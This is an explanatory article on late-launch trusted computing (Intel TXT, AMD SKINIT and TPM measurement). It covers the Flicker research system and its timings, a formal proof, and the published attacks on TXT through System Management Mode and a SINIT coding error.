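# Dynamic root of trust for measurement: Intel TXT, AMD SKINIT and late launch

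## How Intel and AMD processors launch measured code on a running computer

A dynamic root of trust for measurement (DRTM) lets a running computer start a chosen program in a protected state, without rebooting, and record in a security chip which program it started. An attacker may already control the operating system that requests the launch. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, writes the DRTM specifications. Intel implements DRTM in its Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), which starts the launch with a processor operation called SENTER. AMD implements it with an instruction called SKINIT. Engineers often call the event a late launch because it happens after the computer has booted. The launched program is usually an operating-system kernel or a hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines.

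The scheme exists because software on a machine has to answer when a remote party asks what the machine is running, and malware with full privileges can forge any answer. The evidence therefore has to come from somewhere the malware cannot edit. On PCs, it comes from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or firmware component that stores records of what ran, signs them and protects keys.

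### Measurements, quotes and sealing

In its developer's guide to TXT, Intel (2025) uses "measurement" to mean a cryptographic hash of code or data. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short number of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the input changes the number, and finding a second input with the same number should take more computing power than anyone has, so the hash can be used to identify the input.

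The TPM keeps measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which hashes the old value together with the new measurement:

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)`

Here H is the hash function, m is the new measurement, and || joins two values end to end. One register can record any number of measurements this way, and its final value depends on all of them and their order. Malware that runs later can add to the record but cannot remove an earlier entry, because that would require reversing H.

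A PCR value doesn't show what was measured, so the computer also keeps a log of its measurements. *Flicker* (McCune, Parno and colleagues, 2008) describes how a remote verifier checks the log against the PCR values. The verifier sends a random number and a list of PCRs. The TPM returns a quote, which is a signature over the random number and the contents of those PCRs. The signing key never leaves the TPM unencrypted, and a certificate ties it to a genuine TPM. The verifier then recomputes the hashes in the log and compares the result with the signed values. The log needs no protection because an altered log won't match the signed values. The random number stops an attacker from resending a quote made before the machine was compromised.

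Sealing uses the same registers locally. A program gives the TPM a secret and a set of PCR values, and the TPM encrypts the secret and will decrypt it only when the PCRs hold those values. If a disk key is sealed to one kernel, another kernel on the same machine cannot unseal it. The TPM encrypts slowly, so programs commonly encrypt most of their data on the main processor and seal only the key.

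### Static and dynamic roots of trust

A static root of trust starts its chain of measurements at power-on. Arm's DRTM specification for its own processors (Arm, 2023), which borrows TCG's concepts, lists the usual stages as boot ROM code, further boot loader stages, the UEFI firmware, an operating-system loader, and finally the kernel or hypervisor. Each stage measures the next before running it. The results go into PCRs 0–15, which only a platform reset can clear.

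The problem with this chain is its length. UEFI firmware can load drivers from plug-in cards, and a malicious one can tamper with the kernel that starts later, so a verifier has to recognise and trust every entry in the log. Sealing is even stricter, because the TPM compares only final values. If ten components each have three acceptable versions and all extend one register, that register has 3^10, or 59,049, acceptable values. A routine firmware update changes the value and locks the machine's owner out of data sealed to the old one.

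A dynamic root begins a new chain whenever a processor instruction triggers it. Arm's stated goal is that the new trusted computing base (TCB) should not depend on anything that ran before the launch. The TCB is everything that must behave correctly for the security claim to hold. The verifier then has to judge the launch mechanism, a loader, and the launched program, and can ignore the boot history. PCs fall short of this goal in at least one respect, because firmware code in System Management Mode keeps running after the launch and can access the launched program's memory.

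The launch can also be repeated without resetting the computer. In one sequence that Intel describes, the firmware launches a measured program for its own use, ends it, and hands control to an operating system, which then launches a different measured program.

### What TCG specified, and when

The Trusted Computing Group specified the TPM registers used for late launch before Intel and AMD processors supported it. Revision 62 of its TPM 1.2 design, *TPM Main Part 1 Design Principles* (2003), is dated 2 October 2003. Version 1.2 introduced dynamic platform configuration registers (PCRs), numbered 17 to 23, which the hardware can reset to zero without a reboot. Version 1.2 relies on localities, which are privilege levels for TPM commands. On Intel machines, locality 0 is for ordinary software, locality 2 for the launched program, locality 3 for Intel's signed launch code, and locality 4 for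 the launch hardware alone.

TCG published its specification for the launch well after the hardware shipped. Intel's first TXT guide dates from May 2006, and in 2008 McCune and colleagues wrote that both AMD and Intel were shipping chips with the feature. In September 2011, an engineer asked on a mailing list whether TCG had a DRTM standard, and an IBM employee replied that the work was still under way and that members could see a draft. Cihula (2011), in *TPM measurement during a PXEboot*, pointed non-members to Intel's existing implementation. Version 1.0.0 of the *TCG D-RTM Architecture* is dated 17 June 2013 in Arm's reference list. It gave common names to the parts of designs that Intel and AMD had already built.

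The dynamic launch event activates the dynamic core root of trust for measurement (D-CRTM), on which everything else depends. The D-CRTM measures a piece of code called the DRTM configuration environment (DCE) and passes control to it. The DCE checks the state of the machine, then measures and starts the dynamically launched measured environment (DLME), which is the program somebody wanted to run. Dmytruk (2024), in *[RFC PATCH 1/9] Documentation/x86*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel's documentation, matches the DCE and DLME to their Intel and AMD counterparts. The processors' launch instructions fill the roles of the launch event and the D-CRTM.

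| TCG role | Intel TXT | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic launch event | The SENTER operation | The SKINIT instruction |
| D-CRTM | Processor logic behind SENTER | Processor logic behind SKINIT |
| DCE | SINIT module, signed by Intel | Secure loader |
| DLME | Measured launched environment (MLE) | Kernel or hypervisor that the secure loader starts |

On AMD processors, the secure loader does not have to start another program. Flicker, a research system for running small pieces of code in isolation, puts the application code in the loader's place.

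### The SKINIT sequence

Before an AMD launch, kernel-level software places the code in the Secure Loader Block (SLB), a 64 KB area of memory whose header gives the code's length and entry point. Only the boot processor may execute SKINIT, so on a multi-core machine the kernel must take work off the other cores and send them an initialisation signal. SKINIT does not save the state of the interrupted system, so the kernel must save it if the system is to resume afterwards.

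The kernel then executes SKINIT with the physical address of the SLB as its only argument. From this point, by McCune and colleagues' account, the processor does the following:

1. It blocks direct memory access (DMA) to the SLB, so that a device such as a network card cannot overwrite the code behind the processor's back.
2. It disables interrupts, which could otherwise return control to whatever was running before, and it disables debugging, even by hardware debuggers.
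3. It makes the TPM reset PCRs 17–23 to zero.
4. It sends the contents of the SLB to the TPM, which hashes them and extends PCR 17 with the result.
5. It enters a plain 32-bit mode without paging and jumps to the entry point.

The protections have to be in place before the SLB is hashed. If a device could still write to the SLB, an attacker could let the TPM measure good code and then replace it before the processor jumps to it.

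SKINIT hashes only the length given in the header. As Dmytruk explains, software can use the rest of the 64 KB to pass unmeasured data to the launched code. The launched code has to treat that data as input from an attacker, or measure it before relying on it.

AMD has since added a second layer on some server processors, a service that runs on the AMD Secure Processor, a separate core inside the chip. AMD's *Dynamic Root of Trust Measurement (DRTM) Service Integration Guide* (2024) describes how it works. Software first calls the service to protect a region of memory from devices. After SKINIT, the service hashes the loader again, checks that the result matches PCR 17, and verifies a signature on the loader. It then extends PCR 17 with the firmware's patch level and some security settings, and PCR 18 with a hash of the signer's public key. Later, the loader calls the service to measure the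 kernel or hypervisor into both registers. The public key is included in the loader image, so a valid signature doesn't establish that the signer is trustworthy, and a verifier must check PCR 18 to decide whether to accept that signer.

### The SENTER sequence

To start a launch on an Intel processor, a loader such as Intel's tboot first puts the program to be launched, which Intel calls the MLE, in memory. It also loads SINIT, an authenticated code module that Intel writes and signs for a particular chipset. The loader then executes the instruction GETSEC[SENTER] on the boot processor.

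1. SENTER sends a message to the chipset and to every other logical processor. Those processors clean up, signal that they are ready, and wait.
2. The boot processor copies SINIT into memory inside the processor itself, hashes it and checks its signature. It will not run a module that fails. Because the module sits in internal memory, neither devices nor other software can alter it while it runs.
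3. The hardware resets PCRs 17–23 to zero and sends the TPM the hash of SINIT along with a four-byte record of the launch parameters. These go into PCR 17.
4. SINIT tests the configuration of the processor and chipset. It also requires the MLE to lie in a range of memory that devices cannot reach by DMA, and refuses the launch otherwise.
5. SINIT measures the MLE, records the measurement in the TPM and passes control to it.
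6. The MLE finishes setting up the machine, then wakes the waiting processors and brings them into the measured environment.

If the processor encounters an error it cannot safely recover from, it writes an error code and resets the whole platform. The code survives the reset, so an administrator can find out what failed.

Intel originally recorded SINIT and the launch policy in PCR 17 and the MLE in PCR 18, but it no longer supports that layout. PCR 17 now holds what Intel calls details, the hashes of the actual components, including the MLE. PCR 18 holds authorities, such as a hash of the key that signed SINIT. This split is meant to simplify maintenance. When Intel ships a new SINIT signed with the same key, PCR 17 changes but PCR 18 can stay the same, so a secret sealed only to PCR 18 can still be unsealed after the update. However, a verifier who checks only PCR 18 cannot detect a rollback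 to an older, weaker SINIT version signed with that key.

### Launch Control Policy and the vendor's signature

Measurement records in the PCRs which program was launched, but it doesn't prevent the wrong one from launching. Intel's Launch Control Policy can. The platform's owner stores a policy in the TPM's non-volatile memory, with a separate data file for longer lists, and SINIT enforces it during the launch. The policy can restrict which MLEs may start and which platform configurations are acceptable, or it can allow anything. It can also cover the SMM Transfer Monitor, a small hypervisor meant to confine System Management Mode code.

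SINIT measures the policy settings into both PCR 17 and PCR 18, so a remote verifier can tell which rules applied. Intel's list of values for PCR 18 does not include the hash of the MLE. Under a policy that allows any MLE, PCR 18 should therefore be the same for every MLE at launch, and a verifier needs PCR 17 to distinguish them.

The main difference between the two vendors is who writes the code that runs first. Every TXT launch goes through Intel's SINIT. According to Dmytruk and Żygowski (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v2 5/9] x86*, SKINIT uses no code from the processor vendor and relies on an intermediate loader to set up memory protection and prepare the processor. SINIT gives every TXT launch the same platform checks, but it is also in everybody's TCB, so a flaw in it would matter however carefully the owner had written the MLE. On AMD, the owner can choose all the software from the first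 instruction, but then has to get those checks right without help. Dmytruk says AMD's newer service offers stronger security guarantees but has a more complicated programming interface.

### Following PCR 17 through a launch

The original SKINIT gives the cleanest example. Take a TPM 1.2, whose PCRs hold 20-byte SHA-1 hashes.

After a reboot PCR 17 holds −1, which is to say that every bit is a one. When the kernel executes SKINIT, the processor has the TPM reset the register to 0. The TPM then hashes the code in the SLB and extends the register, which leaves

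`PCR 17 = H(0 || H(code))`

Anyone with a copy of the code can compute this value in advance. A verifier who finds it in a fresh quote concludes that the processor launched this code.

An attacker who controls the operating system might try to put that value in PCR 17 without running the code. The attacker can extend the register, but has to start from −1. The first extension gives H(−1 || m) for some m the attacker chooses, the next hashes that result with another value, and so on. To finish on the target, the attacker needs a final input that differs from 0 || H(code) but has the same hash, and a sound hash function prevents the attacker from finding one. Extending the register to 0 first is no easier, because it requires finding an input that hashes to zero.

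The attacker can also execute SKINIT, since any kernel-level code can. The instruction resets the register to 0 but immediately measures whatever is in the SLB. Launching a malicious program therefore leaves the register at H(0 || H(malicious program)), and further extensions can only hash new measurements into that value.

The remaining attack is to reset PCR 17 without a launch. Hardware, rather than mathematics, prevents this, because only the processor can send the reset command, at locality 4, and it does so only as part of SKINIT. If an attacker could send locality 4 commands directly, they could reset the register, send the TPM the good code, and run something else. Arm lists this among the threats that a DRTM platform has to block.

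The attacker's one legitimate way to get the value into PCR 17 is to launch the genuine code. The register keeps its value after that code finishes, which would let an untrusted operating system ask the TPM to unseal the program's secrets. A program that returns control to such a system should therefore extend the register once more before it exits, as Flicker does.

On an Intel machine the first value is slightly different, because the hardware adds the launch parameters p to the hash of SINIT:

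`PCR 17 = H(0 || H(H(SINIT) || p))`

SINIT then extends the register with the MLE's hash and about a dozen other items, depending on the platform. The same argument against forgery applies, but the verifier now needs the event log to see how the final value was produced.

### What a launch does not promise

A correct value in PCR 17 identifies the code that started, but is not evidence that the code is secure. The launch measures the program only once, at the start. If a launched hypervisor has a bug in how it handles network packets, an attacker can later exploit it to take control of the hypervisor, and PCR 17 will still hold the approved value. A verifier's trust therefore has to come from examining the code, which is feasible for a few hundred lines but much less so for a full kernel.

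A launch also does not protect against denial of service. McCune and colleagues leave these attacks out of their threat model because a malicious operating system can always power the machine down. Arm excludes availability for a similar reason, since the adversary may control the software that is supposed to start the launch and can choose not to start it. The verifier can withhold its secrets until it receives a good quote, but it cannot force the launch to happen.

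## Flicker and the cost of launching small pieces of code

AMD and Intel designed late launch to start a hypervisor or security kernel that would then keep running. Flicker instead pauses the operating system, uses late launch to run one security-sensitive function, such as a password check, and then resumes the operating system. McCune and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, built Flicker on an AMD machine and presented it at the EuroSys conference in 2008. They call the protected function a piece of application logic (PAL).

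Flicker's attraction is its small TCB. By the Flicker paper's count, launching the Xen hypervisor would add almost 50,000 lines to an application's TCB, and the operating system that manages Xen's virtual machines could add millions more. Flicker adds fewer than 250. That figure is a minimum, because a PAL starts with no memory allocator, cryptography or TPM driver. A PAL that needs a secure channel to a remote party has to include nearly all of Flicker's optional modules, which total about 4,400 lines, still less than a tenth of Xen's count.

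McCune and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the firmware, the operating system and any plug-in device that can access memory, and who regains control of the machine between sessions. The attacker can also carry out simple physical attacks, such as opening the case or attaching a hardware debugger, but cannot eavesdrop on the fast bus between processor and memory.

### A Flicker session

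1. An application passes the PAL and its inputs to Flicker's kernel module, which puts them in memory.
2. The module suspends Linux and executes SKINIT.
3. A small core of Flicker code inside the SLB sets up the memory segments and calls the PAL, which does its work and writes its outputs to an agreed location.
4. The core erases any secrets the PAL left in memory.
5. The core extends PCR 17 with measurements of the inputs and outputs, the verifier's random number and, last of all, a fixed public constant.
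6. The core restores Linux's page tables and returns to the module, which turns interrupts back on.

The kernel module is part of the untrusted system. If a compromised kernel tampers with the PAL in the first two steps, the value in PCR 17 will differ from the expected one.

Any software can extend PCR 17 once Linux is running again, so without the constant, a compromised kernel could extend the register with the hash of a false result and pass that off as the PAL's output. A verifier knows that anything extended after the constant did not come from the PAL. The constant also prevents later software from unsealing the PAL's secrets.

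By default, this protection does not extend to the operating system. A PAL can read and write all of the machine's physical memory, so a buggy one could corrupt the operating system it interrupted. McCune and colleagues wrote an optional five-line module that runs the PAL at a lower privilege level and confines it to its own memory.

### Keeping state between sessions

A PAL that waited for a network message would need a network stack in its TCB and would freeze the machine while it waited. Instead, the PAL can exit, and a new session can start when the message arrives. To pass its state to that session, the PAL first seals its data to the value that PCR 17 will hold just after SKINIT launches the next PAL, which can be the same program or a different one. The operating system stores the encrypted data but cannot read it.

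Sealing keeps data secret and lets only the right PAL open it, but does not show that the data is the latest version. A malicious operating system can therefore keep an old copy and supply it later. Suppose a PAL maintains a password database, and a user changes a password because it has leaked. The PAL seals the new database, but at the next session the operating system supplies the previous version. The TPM unseals it because the right PAL is running, and an attacker can log in with the leaked password.

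McCune and colleagues' remedy is a counter that the operating system cannot change. The PAL increments the counter every time it seals data, and includes the new count in the sealed package. When it unseals the data, it compares the stored count with the current one and rejects the data if the two differ. The TPM can hold the counter in its non-volatile memory and let only the right PAL access it. They only sketched this design, and a power failure can make the PAL reject legitimate data. If the power fails after the counter goes up but before the new package reaches the disk, the only surviving copy has the old count.

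The problem probably extends well beyond Flicker. *SoK* (2022), a survey of hardware-protected execution, reports that all the sealing schemes it covers closely resemble the TPM's original scheme.

### Where the time goes

The main test machine was an HP dc5750 desktop with a 2.2 GHz dual-core AMD Athlon64 processor and a Broadcom TPM. *How Low Can You Go?*, a companion paper by McCune, Parno and colleagues from the same year, added an AMD server without a TPM and an Intel machine with one. The table gives the average time from the launch instruction to the first instruction of the launched code.

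| Size of launched code | SKINIT, with TPM | SKINIT, no TPM | SENTER, with TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 KB | 0.0 ms | 0.01 ms | 26.4 ms |
| 4 KB | 11.9 ms | 0.6 ms | 26.9 ms |
| 16 KB | 45.0 ms | 2.2 ms | 28.4 ms |
| 32 KB | 89.2 ms | 4.4 ms | 30.5 ms |
| 64 KB | 177.5 ms | 8.8 ms | 34.4 ms |

Putting the AMD processor into its protected state takes almost no time, as the 0 KB row shows. The delay comes from sending the code to the TPM, which receives it one to four bytes at a time and makes the bus wait after each command. For a full 64 KB block, McCune and colleagues attribute almost 170 ms to the TPM.

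The Intel machine starts slower because its TPM has to hash Intel's signed launch module, which is just over 10 KB. The module then hashes the program on the main processor and sends the TPM only the 20-byte result, so launch time barely grows with the program's size.

Flicker uses the same technique on AMD. SKINIT protects the whole 64 KB from devices even when the header declares a shorter length, so Flicker starts with a 4,736-byte stub that contains little more than a hash function and enough TPM code to extend a register. The TPM hashes only the stub, which then hashes the full 64 KB on the main processor and extends PCR 17 with the result before passing control to the PAL. This reduced the average SKINIT time to about 14 ms.

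With that fixed, the launch takes only a small part of the total time. The first application that McCune and colleagues measured was a rootkit detector, which an administrator can run on a remote laptop before letting the laptop join a company network. The PAL hashes the kernel's code, its system call table and its loaded modules, and the administrator compares the result with known good values. A query took 1.02 seconds on average. The TPM spent 972.7 ms of that producing the quote, while SKINIT took 15.4 ms and hashing the kernel took 22 ms.

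The quote delays the administrator but hardly affects the laptop's user, because the TPM produces it after Linux has resumed. The machine freezes for only about 40 ms. Running the detector every 30 seconds did not measurably change the time to compile a Linux kernel, which stayed at about 7 minutes 22 seconds.

Unsealing is worse, because it happens inside the session, with everything else on the machine stopped. The second application is for volunteer computing projects, which send each piece of work to several untrusted machines and compare the answers. With Flicker, a single machine can do the work and attest to the result. The PAL has to pause regularly so that the owner can use the computer, and each time it resumes it spends 14.3 ms on SKINIT and 898.3 ms unsealing the key that protects its saved state. Overhead takes up 47% of the session if the PAL works for one second between pauses,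 30% for two seconds, 18% for four and 10% for eight. Even at two seconds, this method wastes less computation than giving the same job to three machines.

Flicker's SSH application is meant to keep a user's password from malware on the server. In the first session, a PAL creates a key pair, seals the private key and outputs the public key with proof of its origin. The user's machine encrypts the password with the public key. In the second session, the PAL unseals the private key, decrypts the password and outputs only a salted hash, so the readable password exists on the server only while the PAL is running. The ordinary server software then compares the hash with its password file.

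The user waits 1,221 ms for the password prompt and about 940 ms after typing the password, compared with 210 ms and 10 ms on an unmodified server. Unsealing accounts for 905 ms of the second delay. A certificate authority built the same way takes 906 ms to sign a certificate, of which the signature itself takes less than 5 ms.

The TPM was the bottleneck in every application. A better chip would have helped, but not enough. An Infineon TPM could unseal in 391 ms and produce a quote in 331 ms, but it took about 213 ms longer than the Broadcom chip to seal. In the companion paper, McCune and colleagues calculated that a session that unseals old state and seals new state would take 579 ms, even using the fastest chip they had measured for each operation. These figures are for TPMs sold around 2008, so they are a poor guide to how long a session would take on a current machine.

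Stopping a computer for seconds at a time could also cause data loss. McCune and colleagues tested this by copying large files between disks, a CD-ROM drive and a USB drive while running sessions that averaged 8.3 seconds, with 37 ms for Linux in between. Every file arrived intact. Users can still lose keystrokes and network packets during a session, and a test on one desktop doesn't establish that every disk controller would work correctly through such pauses.

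### Proposed hardware changes

The two 2008 papers draw different conclusions from the same measurements. The Flicker paper considers the performance good enough for lightly loaded servers and non-urgent jobs. *How Low Can You Go?* calls the approach impractical on existing hardware, and notes that AMD and Intel designed late launch for very infrequent use, perhaps once per boot. The second conclusion seems right for anything interactive.

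McCune and colleagues proposed changing the processor, the memory controller and the TPM so that a PAL could run on one core while the operating system used the others. The memory controller would record which core could access each page of memory. When a PAL paused, its pages would become inaccessible to every core and device, so its state could stay in ordinary memory and the TPM would not have to seal it. A new instruction, SLAUNCH, would start or resume a PAL, and the TPM would measure the code only on the first start. Other instructions would let a PAL pause or finish. The operating system could also kill an unresponsive PAL, but the hardware would erase the PAL's memory first.

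PCR 17 can represent only one launched program at a time, so the proposal gives each PAL its own TPM register. The number of these registers limits how many PALs can exist at once.

On existing hardware, switching into or out of a PAL with saved state took between about 200 ms and a full second. McCune and colleagues expected their proposed hardware changes to reduce this to about 0.6 microseconds, a factor of roughly a million. They did not build the hardware, but based their estimate on how long existing AMD and Intel processors take to enter or leave a virtual machine.

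### Later prototypes

The first public version of Flicker ran only on AMD, and version 0.2 added Intel TXT. According to the release notes by McCune and colleagues, version 0.5, from May 2011, combined AMD and Intel support in one code base and added Windows 7. Version 0.7 came out in June 2012 and still required a 32-bit operating system. McCune and colleagues also warn that some firmware versions have faults in their TXT support that can ruin a motherboard.

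Other researchers used late launch similarly. *Reducing the Trusted Computing Base for Applications on Commodity Systems* (McCune, 2009) describes Bumpy, which processes sensitive keystrokes inside a Flicker session so that a keylogger cannot read them. *Trust-in-the-Middle* (2015) presents an authentication proxy that keeps its private keys sealed and starts an Intel late launch whenever it needs them. Most of the proxy runs outside the PAL because it is too complex to run with interrupts disabled. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) combines TXT with the TPM's non-volatile memory and ties access to that memory to PCR values.

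*TEE-aided Write Protection Against Privileged Data Tampering* (Zhao and Mannan, 2019) describes the most practical of these designs, a defence against ransomware called Inuksuk. It stores backup copies of a user's files on a disk partition that the drive itself write-protects. The operating system can read the partition at any time, but writing to it requires a key, which the TPM seals to the Inuksuk program. A late launch starts the program, which unlocks the partition and saves changed files as new versions without overwriting the old ones. If ransomware has encrypted the originals, Inuksuk will copy the encrypted files too, but the earlier versions survive.

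Zhao and Mannan first had to port Flicker to 64-bit Windows 10. Their program runs without an operating system, so it has to drive the disk directly, and it reads at about 32 MB/s and writes at about 42 MB/s. At that speed, writing 10 GB takes about four minutes, during which the user cannot use the computer. They suggest saving files every 8 to 12 hours while the machine is idle, or using a separate computer on the network for the job. A second spent on unsealing hardly matters at that interval, so the design suits late launch better than an SSH login does.

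In their threat model, Zhao and Mannan assume that the manufacturers implemented the processor, chipset, firmware and Intel's SINIT module correctly, and that the user picks a system without known flaws. They acknowledge attacks on TXT through System Management Mode, but argue that Inuksuk is less exposed because no bootloader, hypervisor or operating system takes part in a session. The working prototype is good evidence that the design can be built, and its timings show how long it takes to run. Neither tests the assumptions about the platform, because Inuksuk would run just as well, and at the same speed, if SINIT had an exploitable flaw.

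Argos, a system first described in December 2024, works around the slow TPM without relying on a fresh launch for each operation. It lets a client check that a server has computed correctly on encrypted data. The data stay encrypted throughout, so the platform has to protect only the integrity of the computation, and Argos keeps its attestation secrets in a separate chip such as a TPM. The overhead of attestation is fixed, however long the computation runs. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, the paper that introduced Argos, reports an overhead of 3% for the encrypted computation and 8% for more complex protocols. Argos needs only commodity processors from 2008 onward, but these figures are for TPM-backed attestation and give little indication of the overhead of a late launch.

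*Tyche* (2025) is a small monitor that isolates programs on cloud machines from one another. It normally starts from its own bootloader, so a client has to trust the whole boot chain. A prototype instead uses a late launch through Intel TXT, which removes the boot chain from the TCB and leaves only the monitor's two software components.

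## A formal proof and the published attacks on Intel TXT

Flicker and its successors depend on the launch mechanism working correctly. Other researchers have tested the mechanism itself, either by proving properties of a model or by attacking real machines. *Automated verification of dynamic root of trust protocols (long version)* (Bursuc, Johansen and Xu, 2017) gives the most complete proof. It models late launch in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that a model allows none. Earlier proofs about late launch were done by hand.

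### What the proof covers

The attacker in the model controls the operating system, can use every TPM function, and can start any number of launches with any programs. The attacker can also overwrite System Management Mode (SMM) code through the processor's cache, as researchers had already done on real machines. The model assumes that the processor and the TPM always work correctly.

Bursuc and colleagues proved two properties. One is code integrity: if a launch is active and the PCR holds the value expected for a trusted loader, SMM Transfer Monitor (STM) and program, then those three are in place and the attacker cannot modify them. The other is secrecy: only the intended program can obtain data sealed to that value. The model has a single PCR, whose expected value is

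`PCR = H(H(0 || H(INIT) || H(STM)) || H(P))`

Here INIT is Intel's SINIT module or AMD's secure loader, and P is the launched program.

ProVerif could not finish its search on the original model, because software can extend a PCR without limit and each extension creates a new state to explore. Bursuc and colleagues noticed that the expected value results from exactly two extensions, so they modelled the first two faithfully and then let the attacker set the PCR to any value that represents more than two extensions. This gives the attacker extra freedom but no way to reach the expected value, so a proof for the simplified model also holds for the original. ProVerif checked each property of the simplified model in minutes.

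A model in which every launch failed would satisfy both properties trivially. Bursuc and colleagues therefore also checked that an honest launch could succeed and unseal its data. ProVerif found a candidate sequence of steps but could not confirm it, so they checked it by hand.

The proof applies only to a computer with a working STM. In the model, SMM code can alter the launched program only if the STM allows it. An attacker can replace the STM before a launch, but the processor then measures the replacement and the PCR value is wrong. The attacker cannot change the STM while a launch is active. When Bursuc and colleagues dropped these restrictions, ProVerif found the SMM attacks that researchers had already published, which is a good sign that the model captures real weaknesses.

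The model also cannot represent programming errors. It treats a genuine SINIT module as working correctly, even if the real module has a bug that lets an attacker take it over. Bursuc and colleagues acknowledge this and say that more work is needed to rule out such attacks in practice.

### SMM code survives the launch

SMM code comes with the firmware, can access all of memory, and runs whenever a special interrupt occurs. SENTER blocks these interrupts during the launch but does not measure or remove the SMM code, so the old code can run once the launched program re-enables them.

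In early 2009, Wojtczuk and Rutkowska of the security company Invisible Things Lab demonstrated an attack on TXT in *Attacking Intel® Trusted Execution Technology*. They infected the SMM code on an Intel machine and then launched the Xen hypervisor with tboot, Intel's open-source loader. The launch measured an unmodified Xen and recorded the correct values, but the infected SMM code then altered Xen in memory. The TPM would still release Xen's secrets, and a remote verifier would still accept the machine's quote.

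The attack first required a way into SMM. Only SMM code can read SMM memory, so the researchers needed one bug there before they could read the code and look for others. They used one they had found in the firmware of an Intel motherboard in 2008. A single unsafe design decision had left more than 40 places where an attacker might be able to run code. The researchers exploited two of them and reported the problem to Intel in December 2008. Intel confirmed that it affected mobile, desktop and server motherboards.

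*Another TXT Attack* (Invisible Things Lab, 2009) reports that Intel patched the bugs and worked on a specification for the STM. The patches closed that route into SMM but left the design unchanged. *Intel x86 considered harmful* (Rutkowska, 2015) points out that the firmware can install any SMM code, so malicious firmware does not need a bug. TXT's users therefore still have to trust the firmware unless something confines SMM.

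A launched program could keep the interrupts off for as long as it runs. That may work for a Flicker session of about a second, but Bursuc and colleagues call it impractical in general. Rutkowska suggested that Intel could change SENTER to disable the interrupts permanently, and wrote that Intel had never accepted this as viable.

### The argument over the STM

Intel's answer to the 2009 attack was the STM, which would run the SMM code inside a virtual machine and deny it access to the launched program's memory. The launch would measure the STM, so a verifier could check which STM was present. No STM was available at the time, and Wojtczuk and Rutkowska reported that they and Intel disagreed about why.

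Intel's engineers told the researchers that computer manufacturers or firmware vendors should write the STM. The researchers asked why anyone should trust those companies with an STM if their SMM code was not trustworthy. They also thought that an STM would be harder to write than SMM code. It has to virtualise the processor, memory and devices for the SMM code and work alongside another hypervisor, which requires a standard way for the two to communicate.

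Intel replied that an STM was not that difficult, and that a detailed specification would follow. It also argued that an STM could be safer than SMM code because it would change less often. Manufacturers adapt SMM code to each motherboard, whereas a few generic, well-audited STMs might serve all of them. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska then asked why Intel had not written one, since TXT machines had been on sale for over a year. Intel said there had not been enough market demand. The researchers rejected this, partly because Intel sold motherboards and wrote firmware for them, so it did not have to wait for another manufacturer.

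Intel's point about generic code was reasonable, but users could not benefit until somebody produced the code. As of 2015, Rutkowska had still not seen a real STM. The launched program could obtain the hash of whatever STM the firmware supplied, but had no known good hash to compare it with.

Rutkowska's other objection was that, even with a well-written STM, whoever writes the launched program would have to know everything that needs protection. The SMM code gives the STM a list of the resources it needs, and the launched program gives the STM a list of resources to protect. If the lists conflict, the program can refuse to continue. But the program's list has to include obscure chipset registers that could let an attacker bypass the memory protections. Researchers had already used such registers in several attacks.

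### Intel's later isolation of SMM

Intel has since divided the job into two parts, and Tanda (2024) analysed how both work on a Windows machine. One part, Intel System Resources Defense, runs the SMM interrupt handlers with reduced privileges, and a policy determines which memory, input/output ports and processor registers they can use. Intel supplies the policies, but computer manufacturers can customise them, and a careless manufacturer could set a policy that allows everything. The operating system cannot read SMM memory to check the policy.

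The other part, Intel System Security Report, uses a TXT launch to reveal the policy. Intel writes a small reporting module, which the firmware loads into SMM memory. SINIT measures the module during the launch. The launched Windows code compares the measurement with an Intel-signed reference value, then queries the module for the policy in force. The module uses the STM file format because SINIT can already measure an STM, but it only reports the policy and does not confine anything.

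Windows converts the policy into an isolation level from 1 to 3 and records it in PCR 20. Level 1 sets no requirements for ports or processor registers. Level 2 forbids access to certain ports and a list of registers, and level 3 adds another register to the list. Tanda's machine reached level 3. An attacker who stops the reporting module from loading leaves a trace in the PCRs, but Tanda notes that somebody still has to look for it and react.

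This design answers Rutkowska's first objection, because Intel now provides a known good hash. It only partly answers the second, because somebody still has to decide which registers are dangerous, and Tanda could not tell why Windows checks some and not others. The design shifts the need for unlimited trust from manufacturers' SMM code to the code that enforces and reports the policy, which can also have bugs. Vulners' *PT-2025-6493 · Intel · Intel(R) System Security Report/System Resources Defense*, a vulnerability database entry, describes a memory-handling flaw in some versions of this firmware.

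Current Intel chips support SMM isolation, but it is unclear how many computers use it. Intel (2026) describes both parts in its May 2026 datasheet for the Core Series 3 processors. In its 2026 platform security report, Intel (2026) lists System Resources Defense as a feature, but warns that not every platform has every feature. It also says that Microsoft or the computer's manufacturer enables TXT. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the processor alone whether a machine isolates SMM. Neither document gives the number of machines that do.

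Linux was behind Windows in early 2026. The developer Daniel Smith, quoted by Biesheuvel (2026), in *[PATCH v15 00/28] x86* in a February discussion of patches that add TXT launch to the kernel, said that checking Intel's report would allow Linux to remove SMM handlers from the TCB. Linux had not yet integrated that check. Biesheuvel raised a similar problem with UEFI runtime services, firmware functions that the kernel can call after booting. They still worked after a secure launch, so firmware code that the launch was supposed to exclude was running with the kernel's privileges. Biesheuvel suggested disabling them by default, and Smith favoured an option to measure them.

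### Two coding errors in SINIT

In December 2009, Wojtczuk, Rutkowska and their colleague Alexander Tereshkin described Invisible Things Lab's next attack, which did not involve SMM. An attacker could make SINIT misconfigure VT-d, the Intel hardware that limits the memory that devices can access. The launch appeared to succeed, but malicious code that had been running beforehand could then take over the new hypervisor by using a device to write to its memory.

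This attack broke the assumption that SINIT does its checks correctly. The design relied on SINIT to protect the launched program from devices, but a coding error stopped it from doing so. The researchers told Intel in late September and waited for a patch before publishing, according to The Register's *Intel patches critical security bug in vPro software* (2009). Intel published its advisory, *SINIT misconfiguration allows for Privilege Escalation* (2009), on 21 December, with new SINIT modules for five chipset families. Intel rated the flaw "Important" and knew of no attacks that used it.

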